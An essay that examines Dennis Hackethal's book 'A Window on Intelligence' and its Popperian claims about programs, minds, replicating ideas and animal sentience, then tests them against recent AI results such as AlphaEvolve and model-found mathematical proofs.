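# Dennis Hackethal's "A Window on Intelligence": its claims and its reception

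## The book and its account of programs as knowledge

*A Window on Intelligence* is a book about minds and computer programs by the software engineer Dennis Hackethal, who published it himself on 28 June 2020. Its subtitle is *The Philosophy of People, Software, and Evolution – and Its Implications*. Hackethal wants to unify software engineering with reasoning in general. He thinks this will help people build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means software that creates knowledge the way a person does. He announced the book on his podcast as a book for general readers.

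*A Window on Intelligence* has ten chapters. The first covers the origin of computer programs, and the next four cover how people know things, knowledge in computers, universality, and creativity. Chapter 6 is titled "All People Are Software Engineers". The last four cover current intelligence research, its ethics and dangers, psychotherapy as a programmer sees it, and life among the stars.

Do Explain, a podcast that interviewed Hackethal about the book, introduced him as an intelligence researcher in Silicon Valley and the host of *Artificial Creativity*, a show about how to create AGI. His sources are mostly philosophical. He recommended an essay by Karl Popper and two chapters by David Deutsch as further reading for one episode of that show, and nearly everything in his first chapter builds on those two writers.

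### What Hackethal takes from Popper and Deutsch

Popper, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, rejected induction, the idea that people gain knowledge by generalising from repeated experience. One objection is that no number of observations logically entails a general law. Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who has developed Popper's philosophy, thinks this objection understates the problem, because much of what science predicts is unlike anything people have experienced. *The Case for a Critical Rationalist Approach to AGI* (2019), an essay with the same starting point as Hackethal's book, quotes Deutsch's example of the atomic bomb. Before 1945 nobody had seen a nuclear explosion, yet physicists predicted the first one accurately, so they can hardly have extrapolated it from earlier ones.

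Popper replaced induction with conjecture and criticism. In his account, people guess a solution to a problem, look for errors in the guess, and discard or repair it when they find one. Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, gives the example of Anaxagoras, who proposed around 450 BC that the stars are distant suns. The idea did not come from evidence, though evidence can later eliminate such a conjecture. On this view, passing a test shows only that a theory has survived, not that it is more probable. This position is called critical rationalism, and its supporters admit that it is not widely accepted. Hackethal applies it to his own opinions, writing in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum that he uses no credences (numerical degrees of belief) and holds a view as long as he knows of no unaddressed criticism of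 it.

Testability is not enough to make an explanation good, since a myth can also make testable predictions. Deutsch therefore requires that a good explanation be hard to vary, meaning that changing its parts spoils its ability to explain. His standard example of a bad explanation is the Greek story that the seasons follow the sadness of the goddess Demeter. Another god could replace Demeter without changing the predictions, and a different divine mood could have explained different seasons. The modern explanation relies on the tilt of the Earth's axis. The angle and a few other quantities can be adjusted, but geometry fixes most of the rest. *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory* (Deutsch, 2015) gives three marks of a bad explanation: it seems not to account for what it is meant to explain, it conflicts with explanations that are otherwise good, or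 it could easily be adapted to account for anything.

Elton observed that nobody had yet formalised the hard-to-vary principle. He also pointed out that it must limit which variations are allowed, because enough additions and deletions can turn any explanation into any other. The same difficulty arises when Hackethal applies the principle to software.

### From navigation tables to programs

In *A Window on Intelligence*, Hackethal takes his example of an early programming problem from seafaring, where navigators relied on tables of logarithms and cosines. People employed as "computers" compiled the tables by hand, and their errors led to deaths. The German engineer Johann Müller in the late 1700s, and then Charles Babbage in England, conceived the difference engine, a machine that would do the calculating. Babbage later designed the analytical engine, which Hackethal calls the first universal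 computer anyone envisioned.

The story illustrates Hackethal's definition of a problem as a conflict between two or more ideas. Babbage faced two such conflicts: the tables were less accurate than people wanted, and sailors were dying despite the wish to save them. Instant messaging similarly resolves a conflict between the desire to talk in real time and the slowness of the post.

The definition works less well later in the chapter, where Hackethal argues that when two ideas conflict, at least one must be false, because reality contains no such conflict. He uses this to present programming as a search for truth. The inference fits rival theories but not the Babbage example. "The tables contain errors" was true, and "we want tables without errors" is a wish, which cannot be false in the way a theory can. One could repair the example by finding a theory behind the wish, such as that careful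 clerks can produce error-free tables, and that theory was false. But the conflict would then be between that theory and the errors in the tables, which is not the conflict Hackethal describes.

His account of what a programmer does next is entirely Popperian. The programmer guesses a solution, invents others, criticises them all and keeps the best one that survives. If none survives, the programmer guesses again. "There is no other way," Hackethal writes. He calls this process evolution and says he means it literally. In his view, a good program is a product of evolution, so it can be called adapted in the full sense of the word.

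Whether that is right depends on what "evolution" means. Hackethal describes it as trial and error correction, and in that sense the claim is true but modest. Biologists usually mean something stricter, in which things are copied with variations that arise regardless of whether they would be useful. Software can evolve, and improve, in this stricter sense too. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) planted five bugs in each of 11 programs, then made random edits and kept 5,000 variants per program that still passed the existing tests. In eight of the programs, at least one variant also fixed a planted bug, although the tests for those bugs had played no part in the selection.

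Programmers rarely change code at random, though. Someone fixing a sorting routine starts from a suspicion about which line is at fault. A critical rationalist can answer that the suspicion is itself a guess, and that the earlier guesses behind it were blind. That may be true, but it is a theory about minds, and watching people program does not establish it. Hackethal offers such a theory later in the book, proposing that ideas copy themselves.

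### Good programs and hard-to-vary programs

Hackethal defines a good program as one that is adapted to its problem, meaning that few changes would make it better at solving the problem and most would make it worse. He also makes the stronger claim that every part plays a vital role, and that changing any part would break the program's ability to solve the problem. A bad program is easy to vary, either internally, when someone can improve it by dropping or altering parts, or externally, when it is not adapted to any particular purpose.

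A small program shows the attraction of this. In the Gregorian calendar a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years divisible by 100 are not, except that years divisible by 400 are. A program for the rule is one line:

`year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)`

Here `%` gives the remainder after division. Without the clause about 400, the program would wrongly treat 2000 as a non-leap year, and if both exceptions were removed, it would wrongly treat 1900 as a leap year. A different program could simply store a list of the 49 leap years from 1901 to 2100. Removing 1996 from the list or adding 1997 would leave the other entries unchanged. A list could just as easily hold the leap years of a quite different calendar, and this one gives no information about 2104.

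Hackethal's definition does not match the intuition that the rule is hard to vary and the list is easy to vary. Removing 1996 from the list makes it give a wrong answer for 1996, so it performs worse. The same is true of removing any other entry, and of adding nearly any number. Measured by how many changes make it worse, the list is about as hard to vary as a program can be. Its flaw is Deutsch's third fault, that one could adapt it to anything. Hackethal's category of external ease does not quite cover this flaw either, since the list has a definite purpose. The rule, meanwhile, can be changed without harm. With 100 replaced by 25 and 400 by 16, it still gives the right answer for every year, because the first test has already established divisibility by 4. Elton's point about the class of variations applies here, since "most changes" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which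 changes count.

Hackethal says that all popular principles of software engineering, including modularity and reusability, are special cases of being hard to vary. Modularity is the practice of building a program from separate parts so that a programmer can replace one without touching the others. On its face, Hackethal's claim is backwards, because programmers divide code into modules to make it easy to change. Programmers consider code bad when it resists change because every part depends on every other and any edit breaks something far away.

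Hackethal has a partial defence because he says a good program is hard to vary *while solving the problem it purports to solve*. A modular program may be easy to adapt to a new problem but hard to improve on for its current one. This defence does not cover modules that have several acceptable versions. For example, a programmer can replace one sorting routine with another while the program's purpose stays the same and the rest of it runs as before. One could add "and remain easy to maintain" to the problem, so that tangled code fails to solve it, but if critics may rewrite the problem whenever the definition gives an unwelcome answer, the definition itself becomes easy to vary. It seems defensible to claim only that the interfaces in good modular code (the agreed ways in which modules exchange data) are hard to vary, while the code inside the modules need not be.

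Schulte and colleagues measured something close to how often changing part of a working program breaks it. They were studying how software might evolve, eight years before Hackethal's book, so the comparison with his definition is not theirs. They took 22 programs totaling over 150,000 lines of code and copied, deleted or swapped randomly chosen statements or machine-level instructions, one edit at a time. They edited only code that the tests ran, and they counted edits that compiled to identical machine code only once. On average, 36.8% of the edited programs still passed every test, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%.

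Weak tests partly explain this result. Large everyday programs, whose tests covered little of the code, averaged 43.7%. But four textbook sorting programs, with tests that exercised every statement, still averaged 26.7%. For one of them, bubble sort, the researchers checked 35 surviving variants by hand and found that all were valid sorting programs. Twelve differed only in the spacing of the output, ten changed internal variables with no effect, and six did some unnecessary computation.

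Nearly two thirds of the edits broke something, so Hackethal's weaker statement still holds for the average program. The results are strong evidence against his stronger one, that changing any part of a good program destroys its ability to do its job. In his favour, some variants that passed the tests may still have performed worse, since those with superfluous computing, and one more that had lost an optimisation, probably ran slower. Changing a program's spacing is also rather like rewording a theory, which would not count against the theory. A defender could say that only the underlying method has to be hard to vary, not the text of the program, but methods have alternatives too. One program can find the smallest of three numbers by comparing them pairwise, and another can sort them and take the first. Schulte and colleagues use this pair to show that one specification can have several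 correct implementations that differ in more than wording.

Hackethal also wants the definition to support the claims that hard-to-vary programs contain truth and are not merely useful, and that programming is therefore an effort to create explanatory knowledge. He leaves the details to chapter 3. The code for the leap-year rule, however, gives correct answers without explaining why the rule has exceptions. The exceptions make the average calendar year 365.2425 days long, very close to the 365.2422 days of the cycle of seasons. That explanation is in astronomy books and in the heads of people who have read them. Deutsch draws the same distinction in science between the predictions a theory implies and the explanations it consists of. A program can embody knowledge in the sense that it fits its problem and did not get that way by luck, but calling that knowledge explanatory takes a separate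 argument.

### Can a computer simulate anything?

Chapter 1 also includes a claim about what computers can do, which the later chapters on minds depend on. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an idealised machine that can run the program of any other machine of its kind. Present-day computers have the same ability, called computational universality, given enough time and memory. Hackethal makes a much stronger claim, writing that a universal Turing machine can simulate any physical process and that its possible motions correspond one to one with the possible motions of anything.

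Turing did not prove this. The Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that a person could carry out by rote. *Philosophical Aspects of Quantum Information Theory* distinguishes it from theses about what physical systems can compute, which people often confuse with it. In 1985, Deutsch proposed a physical claim roughly like Hackethal's, that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. He saw this principle as the hidden basis of the Church-Turing thesis, a view that *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* disputes.

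Deutsch regards the matter as settled. In an essay quoted in the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he says that universality was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s using the quantum theory of computation. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, call the principle a conjecture about physics. They have a stake in the dispute because they believe AGI is impossible, but they seem to be right here. A proof based on quantum theory is only as secure as that theory's description of nature, and Deutsch, as a Popperian, expects even the best physical theories to be false somewhere.

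Hackethal's wording raises two smaller problems. Deutsch showed that a classical Turing machine cannot simulate quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, and introduced the universal quantum computer for that reason. This matters little here, because a Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer if given exponentially more time, as *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) explains. The one-to-one correspondence is a more serious problem. Programs are finite strings of symbols, so one can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. If positions vary continuously, as standard physics has it, one cannot number the possible motions this way, so there are more motions than programs. However, the book's argument requires only that, for any physical process and any degree of accuracy short of perfection, some program can simulate the process that accurately.

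The argument then extends to minds. The brain is a physical object, so some program can do what it does. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this holds only for someone who has the equations and the starting state, and that nobody can obtain either for the roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles of a brain. This is a strong objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but a weaker one to trying to understand what a mind does and then writing a program that does the same, as *The Case for a Critical Rationalist Approach to AGI* recommends.

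Knowing that a computer is universal is not enough to know which program to write. Every laptop is universal in Turing's sense, but that alone does not enable it to explain anything. Deutsch uses the term "universal explainer" for a being that can create any explanation that can be created, and he and his followers think that is what a person is. If they are right, the difference between a person and a laptop is in their software.

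## Self-replicating ideas as an explanation of minds and people

According to Hackethal, the software that makes the difference between a person and a laptop lets ideas copy themselves. He calls this the neo-Darwinian theory of the mind. In *Theories of AGI*, the notes to a July 2020 episode of his podcast, he referred listeners to the book for the theory. In the episode, he and his guest, Ella Hoeppner, a software engineer and independent AGI researcher, discussed their disagreement about the role of replicators.

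Six months later, Hoeppner (2021) put her side in writing in *Some Criticisms of the Neo-Darwinian Theory of the Mind*, which begins by describing the theory. According to the theory, ideas in a mind are replicators, meaning that they cause copies of themselves to be made. Ideas that copy themselves well become common, and the others dwindle. Occasionally a copy differs slightly from the original, and this new idea may spread better or worse than the original did. Hackethal expects creativity to emerge from this competition, much as adaptations such as wings emerged from competition among genes.

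Richard Dawkins made a related proposal in *The Selfish Gene*, which Hackethal recommended as reading for the episode. Dawkins described tunes and fashions as "memes" that spread by being copied from one person to another, whereas in Hackethal's account ideas copy themselves within a single person's mind.

He also applies this to memory. In a September 2020 episode about Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, he said that memories always depend on long-lived self-replicating ideas. He corrected this in the episode notes, writing that the ideas could be short-lived if they copied themselves often and accurately. Suppose every copy of a remembered phone number fades within a minute, but on average makes one accurate copy first. A person could then remember the number for years.

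The theory also has a historical part, which Hackethal advertises in *Introducing A Window on Intelligence* as a "bold new explanation of how people evolved". As Hoeppner describes it, some ancestor of human beings had ideas that stayed much the same throughout its life. Then a genetic mutation allowed one or more of those ideas to copy themselves. Different replicators began to compete, and the competition eventually produced general intelligence. On this account, only a small genetic change was needed, because the rest of the evolution happened among ideas.

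### Copies and counters

Hoeppner objects that a mind built this way would fill up with duplicates. The most successful ideas would be the ones with the most copies, and a second copy of an idea adds no information. She proposes storing each idea once, with a whole-number "weight" that increases by one whenever the idea would have copied itself. She expects such a mind to behave exactly as Hackethal's would.

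For example, if an idea takes up 1,000 bits and doubles ten times, the resulting 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies would take up 1,024,000 bits. One copy with a counter would take up 1,011, because the number 1,024 has 11 binary digits. After another ten doublings, the copies would take up about a billion bits, and one copy with its counter would take up 1,021.

To produce new ideas as fast as the old version, though, the new version must also simulate copying errors. Suppose one copying in a thousand goes wrong and produces a variant. When the 1,024 copies double again, they produce about one variant on average (1,024 × 0.001 = 1.024), with a 64% chance of at least one. A program that gave the single stored idea only one chance to vary per round would produce a variant about once in a thousand rounds, so it would come up with new ideas about a thousand times more slowly. Instead, the program must use the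 idea's weight, 1,024, to draw at random how many copyings would have gone wrong. It must then store each resulting variant as a new idea with a weight of 1 and raise the original's weight by the number of copyings that went right.

This is not difficult, and population geneticists do much the same when they model a gene pool by counting the copies of each gene variant instead of representing every animal. But counters save a lot of space only if copying is accurate. Growing from one copy to 1,024 takes 1,023 copyings. At one error per thousand, about one of these would produce a variant, so the mind would store two ideas with counters instead of 1,024 copies. If half of all copyings went wrong, and every error produced a different idea, the mind would have to store about 512 different ideas, and the counters would save only about half the space.

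The two versions also behave differently when memory is limited. Suppose a mind has room for 1,000 copies and holds 990 of one idea and 10 of another that copies itself equally well. Each new copy must overwrite an old one. If it overwrites one at random, and copying is perfect, chance will eventually eliminate one of the two ideas, and there is a 99% probability that it will be the rarer one. With counters, both ideas can stay and their weights can keep rising, since even a 20-bit counter can count past a million. Limited space also puts long ideas at a disadvantage in Hackethal's version, because each copy of an idea twice as long displaces twice as much, whereas adding one to a counter is the same operation whatever the length of the idea.

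Hoeppner's version can imitate this with a further rule that caps the total space the copies would have occupied, lowers another idea's weight whenever one idea's weight rises, and deletes any idea whose weight reaches zero. With that rule, the same ideas survive and disappear at the same rates, and she is right that the physical copies contribute nothing to the competition. Without it, her version keeps ideas that Hackethal's would have lost. That might well be an improvement, but she says her version produces the same behaviour in less memory, and this behaviour would be different.

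She had raised the memory point with Hackethal before, and Hoeppner quotes the answer he gave in an article about the theory. He connects her view with Donald Campbell, a psychologist who held that knowledge grows through variation and selective retention. On her view, replication can drive evolution, but evolution does not require it. Hackethal says he is agnostic about whether replication is necessary, but he thinks introducing it into a mind explains a great deal that people could not explain otherwise, or at least not as well or as easily.

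The quoted passage contains no example of this, and the argument needs one in which the two versions differ. The short-lived memories in his podcast correction would not work, because a program could lower a weight as copies fade and raise it as new ones appear. Resistance to damage is a better candidate, since an idea with 1,024 copies survives an injury that would destroy it if it had only one. That would matter in a brain made of fallible cells, but it is an argument for having backups, and Hackethal attributes creativity to the competition.

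His answer predates Hoeppner's post and deals only with whether minds need replication. A search found no later reply, so he appears not to have answered her objections to his accounts of how people evolved and of criticism.

### The first replicating idea

Hoeppner thinks the brain in which an idea first began to copy itself would be unlikely to have free memory, because it had not evolved to hold such ideas. The copies would take space from other ideas and harm the animal, so natural selection would remove the mutation. She compares the result to a form of brain cancer.

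Her assumption about free memory is not obviously right, because animals that learn need some room for what they learn, but Hackethal's own premise supports it. If the ancestor's ideas hardly changed during its life, it had little use for spare memory, and brain tissue takes a lot of energy to maintain.

Useless replicators do survive elsewhere in biology. Nearly half of the human genome derives from transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can copy themselves, or once could, from one place in the genome to another. Many do nothing for their host and some harm it, but they spread because the host's offspring can inherit the extra copies. An idea that fills an animal's brain can't be inherited this way, and it dies with the animal unless others learn it. Offspring can inherit the mutation, but extra copies of the idea don't in themselves make the mutation more common. So the mutation must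 either help the animal or do so little harm that it can spread by chance in a small population.

An idea that copied itself slowly, or only in a small part of the brain, might do little harm of that kind. Hackethal could also use Hoeppner's counter, since a rising weight takes up almost no space. But the counter would prevent only the crowding. If an animal acts on whichever of its ideas has the most copies or the greatest weight, an idea that spreads well will govern its behaviour even if it is useless. A habit of scratching could displace a habit of running from snakes. Replication would help the animal only once something made useful ideas spread better than useless ones.

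### Where criticism would come from

In a person, criticism is supposed to do that job, but Hoeppner doubts that the theory can account for criticism. She grants that copying errors explain conjecture. But criticism, in Popper's sense, means finding a contradiction among ideas, and she does not see why competition between replicators would lead a mind to look for contradictions or try to resolve them.

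Someone might believe that a certain mushroom is safe, that all mushrooms with white gills are poisonous, and that this one has white gills. These beliefs cannot all be true. Yet each might still copy itself, and the contradiction does not affect how fast any of them spreads until something in the mind detects it.

The environment tests genes, so they do not need a way to detect contradictions. A gene that builds a bad wing leaves fewer copies when the bird dies. People can usually reject a bad idea without dying of it, and Popper valued criticism because it lets people's theories die in their place. A theory of the mind therefore has to explain what eliminates a false idea while the person holding it is still alive. Many false ideas are catchy, so an idea can be false without failing to copy itself.

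Perhaps some ideas could evolve to criticise others, since an idea that suppressed its rivals would make room for its own copies. But suppressing a true rival would help it as much as suppressing a false one, so competition would favour ideas that suppress others indiscriminately. One would still have to explain how contradiction in particular came to trigger suppression. Hoeppner allows that something like this might develop, but objects that nobody has said how or why it would.

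This objection seems the most damaging of the three because Hackethal himself defines a problem as a conflict between ideas. If nothing in a mind detects conflicts, the mind cannot notice that it has a problem, so it has nothing to start guessing about. Counters do not help. Hoeppner says her own variant of the theory has the same gap.

### A design that starts from contradictions

Hoeppner had already published her own design, *CTP Theory* (2019), which begins with the missing part. The initials stand for claims, theories and problems. A claim is a statement of fact, such as "my cat is calico" or "my cat is male". A theory is a function that takes claims as input and returns a new claim. Those two example claims contradict each other only indirectly. Given the first claim, the theory that all calico cats are female returns "my cat is female". Given that result, the theory that nothing female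 is male returns "my cat is not male", which directly contradicts the second claim.

The program therefore only has to recognise direct opposites. For example, it can store each claim as a list of numbers marked true or false and look for identical lists with opposite marks. When it finds a pair, it explicitly records the problem. Each derived claim carries a record of its origins, so the program can trace the contradiction back to everything that produced it. It then blindly varies the theories involved until it can no longer derive the contradiction. None of these steps requires ideas to copy themselves.

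Deciding which variation to accept is harder. A program could remove any contradiction by altering a theory so that it never returns an answer, but this would also make the theory useless. Hoeppner called this the most important open problem in her design. In *The Current State of CTP Theory* (2020) she tries to solve it with "requirements", which specify kinds of idea that the mind wants to have. Her example is the planet Mercury, whose orbit did not match the predictions of Newton's theory of gravity. A mind that only avoided contradictions would drop Newton's theory, but if it also required an explanation of how planets move, it would have to keep the theory until something like Einstein's could replace it.

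Wishes, such as Babbage's wish for accurate tables, fit Hackethal's definition of a problem badly, and requirements may also help here by giving wishes their own category. In *Does CTP Theory Need a New Type of Problem?* (2019), Hoeppner worried similarly that "I am hungry" is a problem but perhaps not a contradiction between facts. She had not worked out what form requirements take, how a mind creates them or how it could criticise them, and she said the idea was not yet detailed enough to turn into code.

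Her design also has an efficiency problem. In the 2019 version, a theory runs on every combination of claims in the mind, so a theory that selects three claims would split into a billion branches in a mind with 1,000 claims. Her design is as unfinished as Hackethal's theory, but one can at least identify the step at which her program would find a contradiction.

### Animals without minds

Hackethal also distinguishes sharply between people and other animals. Do Explain lists "why animals aren't intelligent or conscious" among the subjects of its interview with him. He argues for this view in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, but these are separate from the book and may not match its reasoning.

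There Hackethal writes that animals lack "a critical ability" and that sentience comes from this ability alone. Following Deutsch, he thinks an organism either has the ability or does not. He believes neither a stag nor a stag beetle has it, though the right programming could make both sentient. When animals behave like people, he says, they resemble people who follow automatic routines uncritically, as sleepwalkers do. This comparison suggests that by "a critical ability" he means the ability to criticise.

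Sleepwalking is a problem for the argument because sleepwalkers are people and still have the ability to criticise. If they feel nothing, having that ability is not enough for sentience. Sentience might require using it, but a stubbed toe hurts even someone who is not criticising anything. Hackethal could reply that everyone who is awake does some criticising without noticing. But then behaviour that looks automatic is poor evidence that criticism is absent, in animals as well as people.

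Hackethal says he has documented extensive evidence of animals behaving like robots. He also holds that sentience is a philosophical question, which experiments cannot settle until someone has a theory of what subjective experience is, and says he would not accept an experiment merely because it supported him. These positions are compatible only if he uses the evidence of robotic behaviour to answer people who argue that animals must be sentient because they act like humans, and not to establish that animals aren't sentient.

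Another commenter objected that this was "an awfully big bet", given how much suffering is at stake if he is wrong. Hackethal compared the objection to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance that God exists is enough reason to believe in him. By the same reasoning, he said, people should worry about stepping on rocks or shooting characters in video games. The comparison works against anyone who argues only that animals might suffer, but animals, unlike rocks, share ancestors and much of their nervous system with humans. Hackethal says he has answered the arguments from those similarities elsewhere, so the dispute depends on whether those answers are right.

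Hackethal writes that if animals are sentient, harming them is always immoral. Since he thinks they are not sentient, he holds that their moral worth comes from their value to people, for instance as pets or food.

Lövgren later hosted a debate on the question for Do Explain, titled *Sentience, with Walter Veit, Dennis Hackethal, and Matt Guttman*. Veit, a philosopher and theoretical scientist, argued that animals are sentient, and Hackethal argued that they are not. They also discussed whether consciousness arrived in a single jump or evolved gradually.

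In Hoeppner's description of the neo-Darwinian theory, the mutation that started the copying only began a process that eventually led to general intelligence. This allows for minds partway along, although a single mutation may seem to favour a jump. The theory also does not specify when the mutation occurred. If it occurred before the human and chimpanzee lines separated, chimpanzees could have inherited it too. To exclude them, Hackethal would have to say what replicating ideas enable a creature to do that chimpanzees cannot. His comments on sentience suggest that the answer is criticism, which his theory has yet to explain.

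## What the book says AGI requires and why it rejects warnings of danger

In the summary that advertises *A Window on Intelligence*, Hackethal writes that "we have made no progress" in simulating the human mind as AGI, and he promises to explain researchers' mistakes. In the description of his podcast, *Artificial Creativity* (2020), he says that people who want AGI should reject neuroscience and narrow AI, meaning software made for particular tasks. They should find out how minds create knowledge and then build a universal explainer. If he is right, faster computers and more data will not be enough, because researchers lack an explanation of how minds create knowledge.

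As a statement about results, "no progress" is not very informative. In Hackethal's view, an organism either has the critical ability or lacks it. If the same is true of programs, nobody can build a partial AGI, and the statement would stay true until someone built a complete one. Similarly, nobody had flown a powered aeroplane by 1902, but the Wright brothers had already made progress towards one by measuring the lift of differently shaped wings.

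So the diagnosis has to be about understanding, and the remedy assumes that researchers must understand knowledge creation before they can program it. That assumption is not true in general, because in Hackethal's own account evolution produced people, and it did so without understanding anything. Engineers might likewise have trained a system to create knowledge without knowing how it does so. The book's timing makes it a good test of this, since OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, an ancestor of today's chatbots, only a month before the book came out.

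### The case against neuroscience and deep learning

Premises in Hackethal's first chapter would support rejecting neuroscience. He writes that all thinking is computation, and that a computer simulating a physical process does not fake it, because the information processing is the same. If so, a mind would be a program that could run on other hardware, and studying neurons to understand it would be rather like studying transistors to find out how a spreadsheet adds up a column.

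*The Case for a Critical Rationalist Approach to AGI* gives a fuller argument from the same school. It favors working out what a mind does over simulating a brain neuron by neuron. A copied brain would inherit any design flaws that evolution left in it, and it would use much of its computing power to imitate cells. This approach would also have to wait for better brain scanners. The paper concedes that nobody yet understands minds well enough to take the route it prefers.

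These are good reasons not to copy a brain, but much weaker reasons to ignore neuroscience. If the missing piece is understanding, a finding about memory in the brain might suggest a useful guess. A critical rationalist should not object to this, since Popper held that a guess should be judged by whether it survives criticism, not by its source.

The essay also argues that deep learning, the method behind most current AI, will never lead to AGI. In deep learning, a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a network to reduce the errors in its output. The author argues that only conjecture and criticism can create knowledge, whereas training a network resembles an attempt at induction, because the network generalises from patterns in data.

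This argument has trouble with its own premise. If induction is impossible, as critical rationalists hold, then neural networks do not perform it either, even if their designers think they do, and their successes need another explanation. Repeated adjustment to reduce errors might be part of that explanation. The argument also moves too quickly from how engineers train a system to what the system can do afterwards. Natural selection does not work by finding contradictions between ideas, yet it produced people who can find them.

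### A program that improves programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is an awkward case for Hackethal because it works so much like his description of programming. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a second program that scores candidates. AlphaEvolve picks earlier candidates from a database and gives them as input to Gemini, Google's language model, which generates changes to the code. The evaluator runs and scores the changed programs, and AlphaEvolve adds the promising ones to the database and repeats the cycle.

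AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices, which are grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications of single numbers, and the method works for complex numbers. The school method takes 4³ = 64. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice brings the 4×4 case down to 7² = 49. The saving from 49 to 48 grows with the size of the matrices, because one can treat a large matrix as a 4×4 grid of smaller ones and apply the method again at each level. Matrices with 1,024 rows and columns have five levels, so the count falls from 49⁵, about 282 million, to 48⁵, about 255 million.

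In chapter 1, Hackethal writes that every program originates in the programmer's creativity and that improving a program always requires more creativity. He describes creativity there as only guessing and criticism, and AlphaEvolve improves programs by doing both. So either AlphaEvolve is creative, or something other than creativity can improve programs.

Hackethal could answer that the creativity belonged to the engineers who supplied the evaluator. But scoring a multiplication method only requires checking its products and counting its steps, and people could do both for decades without finding the 48-step method. He could also credit the people who wrote all the code and mathematics on which Google trained Gemini. This has some merit, since Gemini's guesses are certainly not blind. But Strassen had also read other people's mathematics, and nobody credits them with his method.

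A better answer would be that AlphaEvolve's evaluator is fixed, so it cannot conclude that the score measures the wrong thing. A mathematician bored with counting multiplications could decide that memory use matters more. This difference is real, but the answer requires more of a creative mind than the trial and error correction described in chapter 1.

### A model refutes a conjecture

In October 2026 an AI system produced a result even though it had no score to improve that anyone would have expected to lead there. The problem, 3-SAT, is to decide whether *n* variables can each be made true or false so that every condition in a list is satisfied. Each condition offers three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every combination can take 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra variable doubles the work. Cleverer methods took fewer steps, but their running time still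 grew exponentially. The exponential time hypothesis is the claim that any method's running time must grow exponentially in the worst case (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*).

Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The exponent in the algorithm's running time grows more slowly than *n*, the number of variables, so on large enough problems it is faster than any method whose running time multiplies by a fixed factor with each added variable. It also counts the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether one exists. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. The result is also written in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

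This is strong evidence against the view that such systems can only extend patterns in what people have written. Computer scientists had relied on the hypothesis since 1999, so the pattern in their papers favored it. In Popper's terms, the model produced a bold conjecture that contradicted accepted opinion and survived an unusually strict check. A critical rationalist would find it hard to deny that knowledge grew.

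Muendel, a writer influenced by Popper and Deutsch, wrote of an earlier case that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, "did not create knowledge" but uncovered new efficiencies, which people could then use to create knowledge. A faster algorithm is plainly an efficiency, but the existence of this one refuted a theory about computation before anyone had used the algorithm.

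The objection is stronger if "knowledge" means explanation. The website that hosts the 3-SAT paper labels it as mostly AI-generated text of which people understand "some parts". Someone who wants to know why the algorithm works may find the paper as unsatisfying as the code for the leap-year rule. Still, the fact that people only partly understand an argument, as students do with most proofs, does not show that the argument explains nothing.

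### Who chooses the problem

Critical rationalists can grant all this and reply that such systems solve problems that people set. Deutsch makes a similar point in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He says human thinking is mainly about "choosing motivations", not turning prompts into output. Science likewise starts when someone sees a problem.

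The reply is stronger as an account of what makes a person than as an account of what creates knowledge. A doctoral student who proves a theorem that her supervisor assigned has created knowledge, even if she would never have chosen the topic. If Hackethal gave this reply, he would have to say that AGI must be able to find problems as well as solve them by conjecture and criticism.

Even the line between setting a problem and solving it is blurry. Anthropic describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to prime numbers. He left the mathematical choices to the model, which tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When he asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of short programs and ran thousands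 of numerical checks. The model did not prove the hypothesis, but it found a new lower bound, a lesser result that Sumner had not asked for. People working with AI proved the hypothesis in November 2026.

Much of this looks like conjecture and criticism. Anthropic reports that some copies reviewed the proofs, searched for counterexamples and proved the result again from scratch. They also downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had found it before. After the first request, Sumner mostly offered encouragement such as "keep going". That gives some support to Deutsch's side, since Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped the model get past its early scepticism about making progress. Sumner supplied the aim and some of the persistence, while the model chose the smaller problems along the way.

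The Decoder also reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch about a future model that worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile quantum physics with gravitation, and could tell the story of why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would change his mind. Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 solved two problems that bear on the search for such a theory. This does not meet Deutsch's test, because the two results are not the theory itself and somebody had already posed both problems.

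Deutsch's example is a harder test than necessary, because most people could not work out quantum gravity either. A more modest discovery would also count against the claim that people supply all the problems. For example, a system with no assigned task might notice a conflict that nobody had pointed out, explain why it mattered, and later drop the problem because someone showed that the reason was bad. A defender of the claim could object that an engineer had switched the system on and trained it to be curious, but parents and teachers do something similar for children. Unless defenders say beforehand how much prompting is too much, they can fit their answer to any result, which is one of Deutsch's marks of a bad explanation.

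### Hackethal against Bostrom

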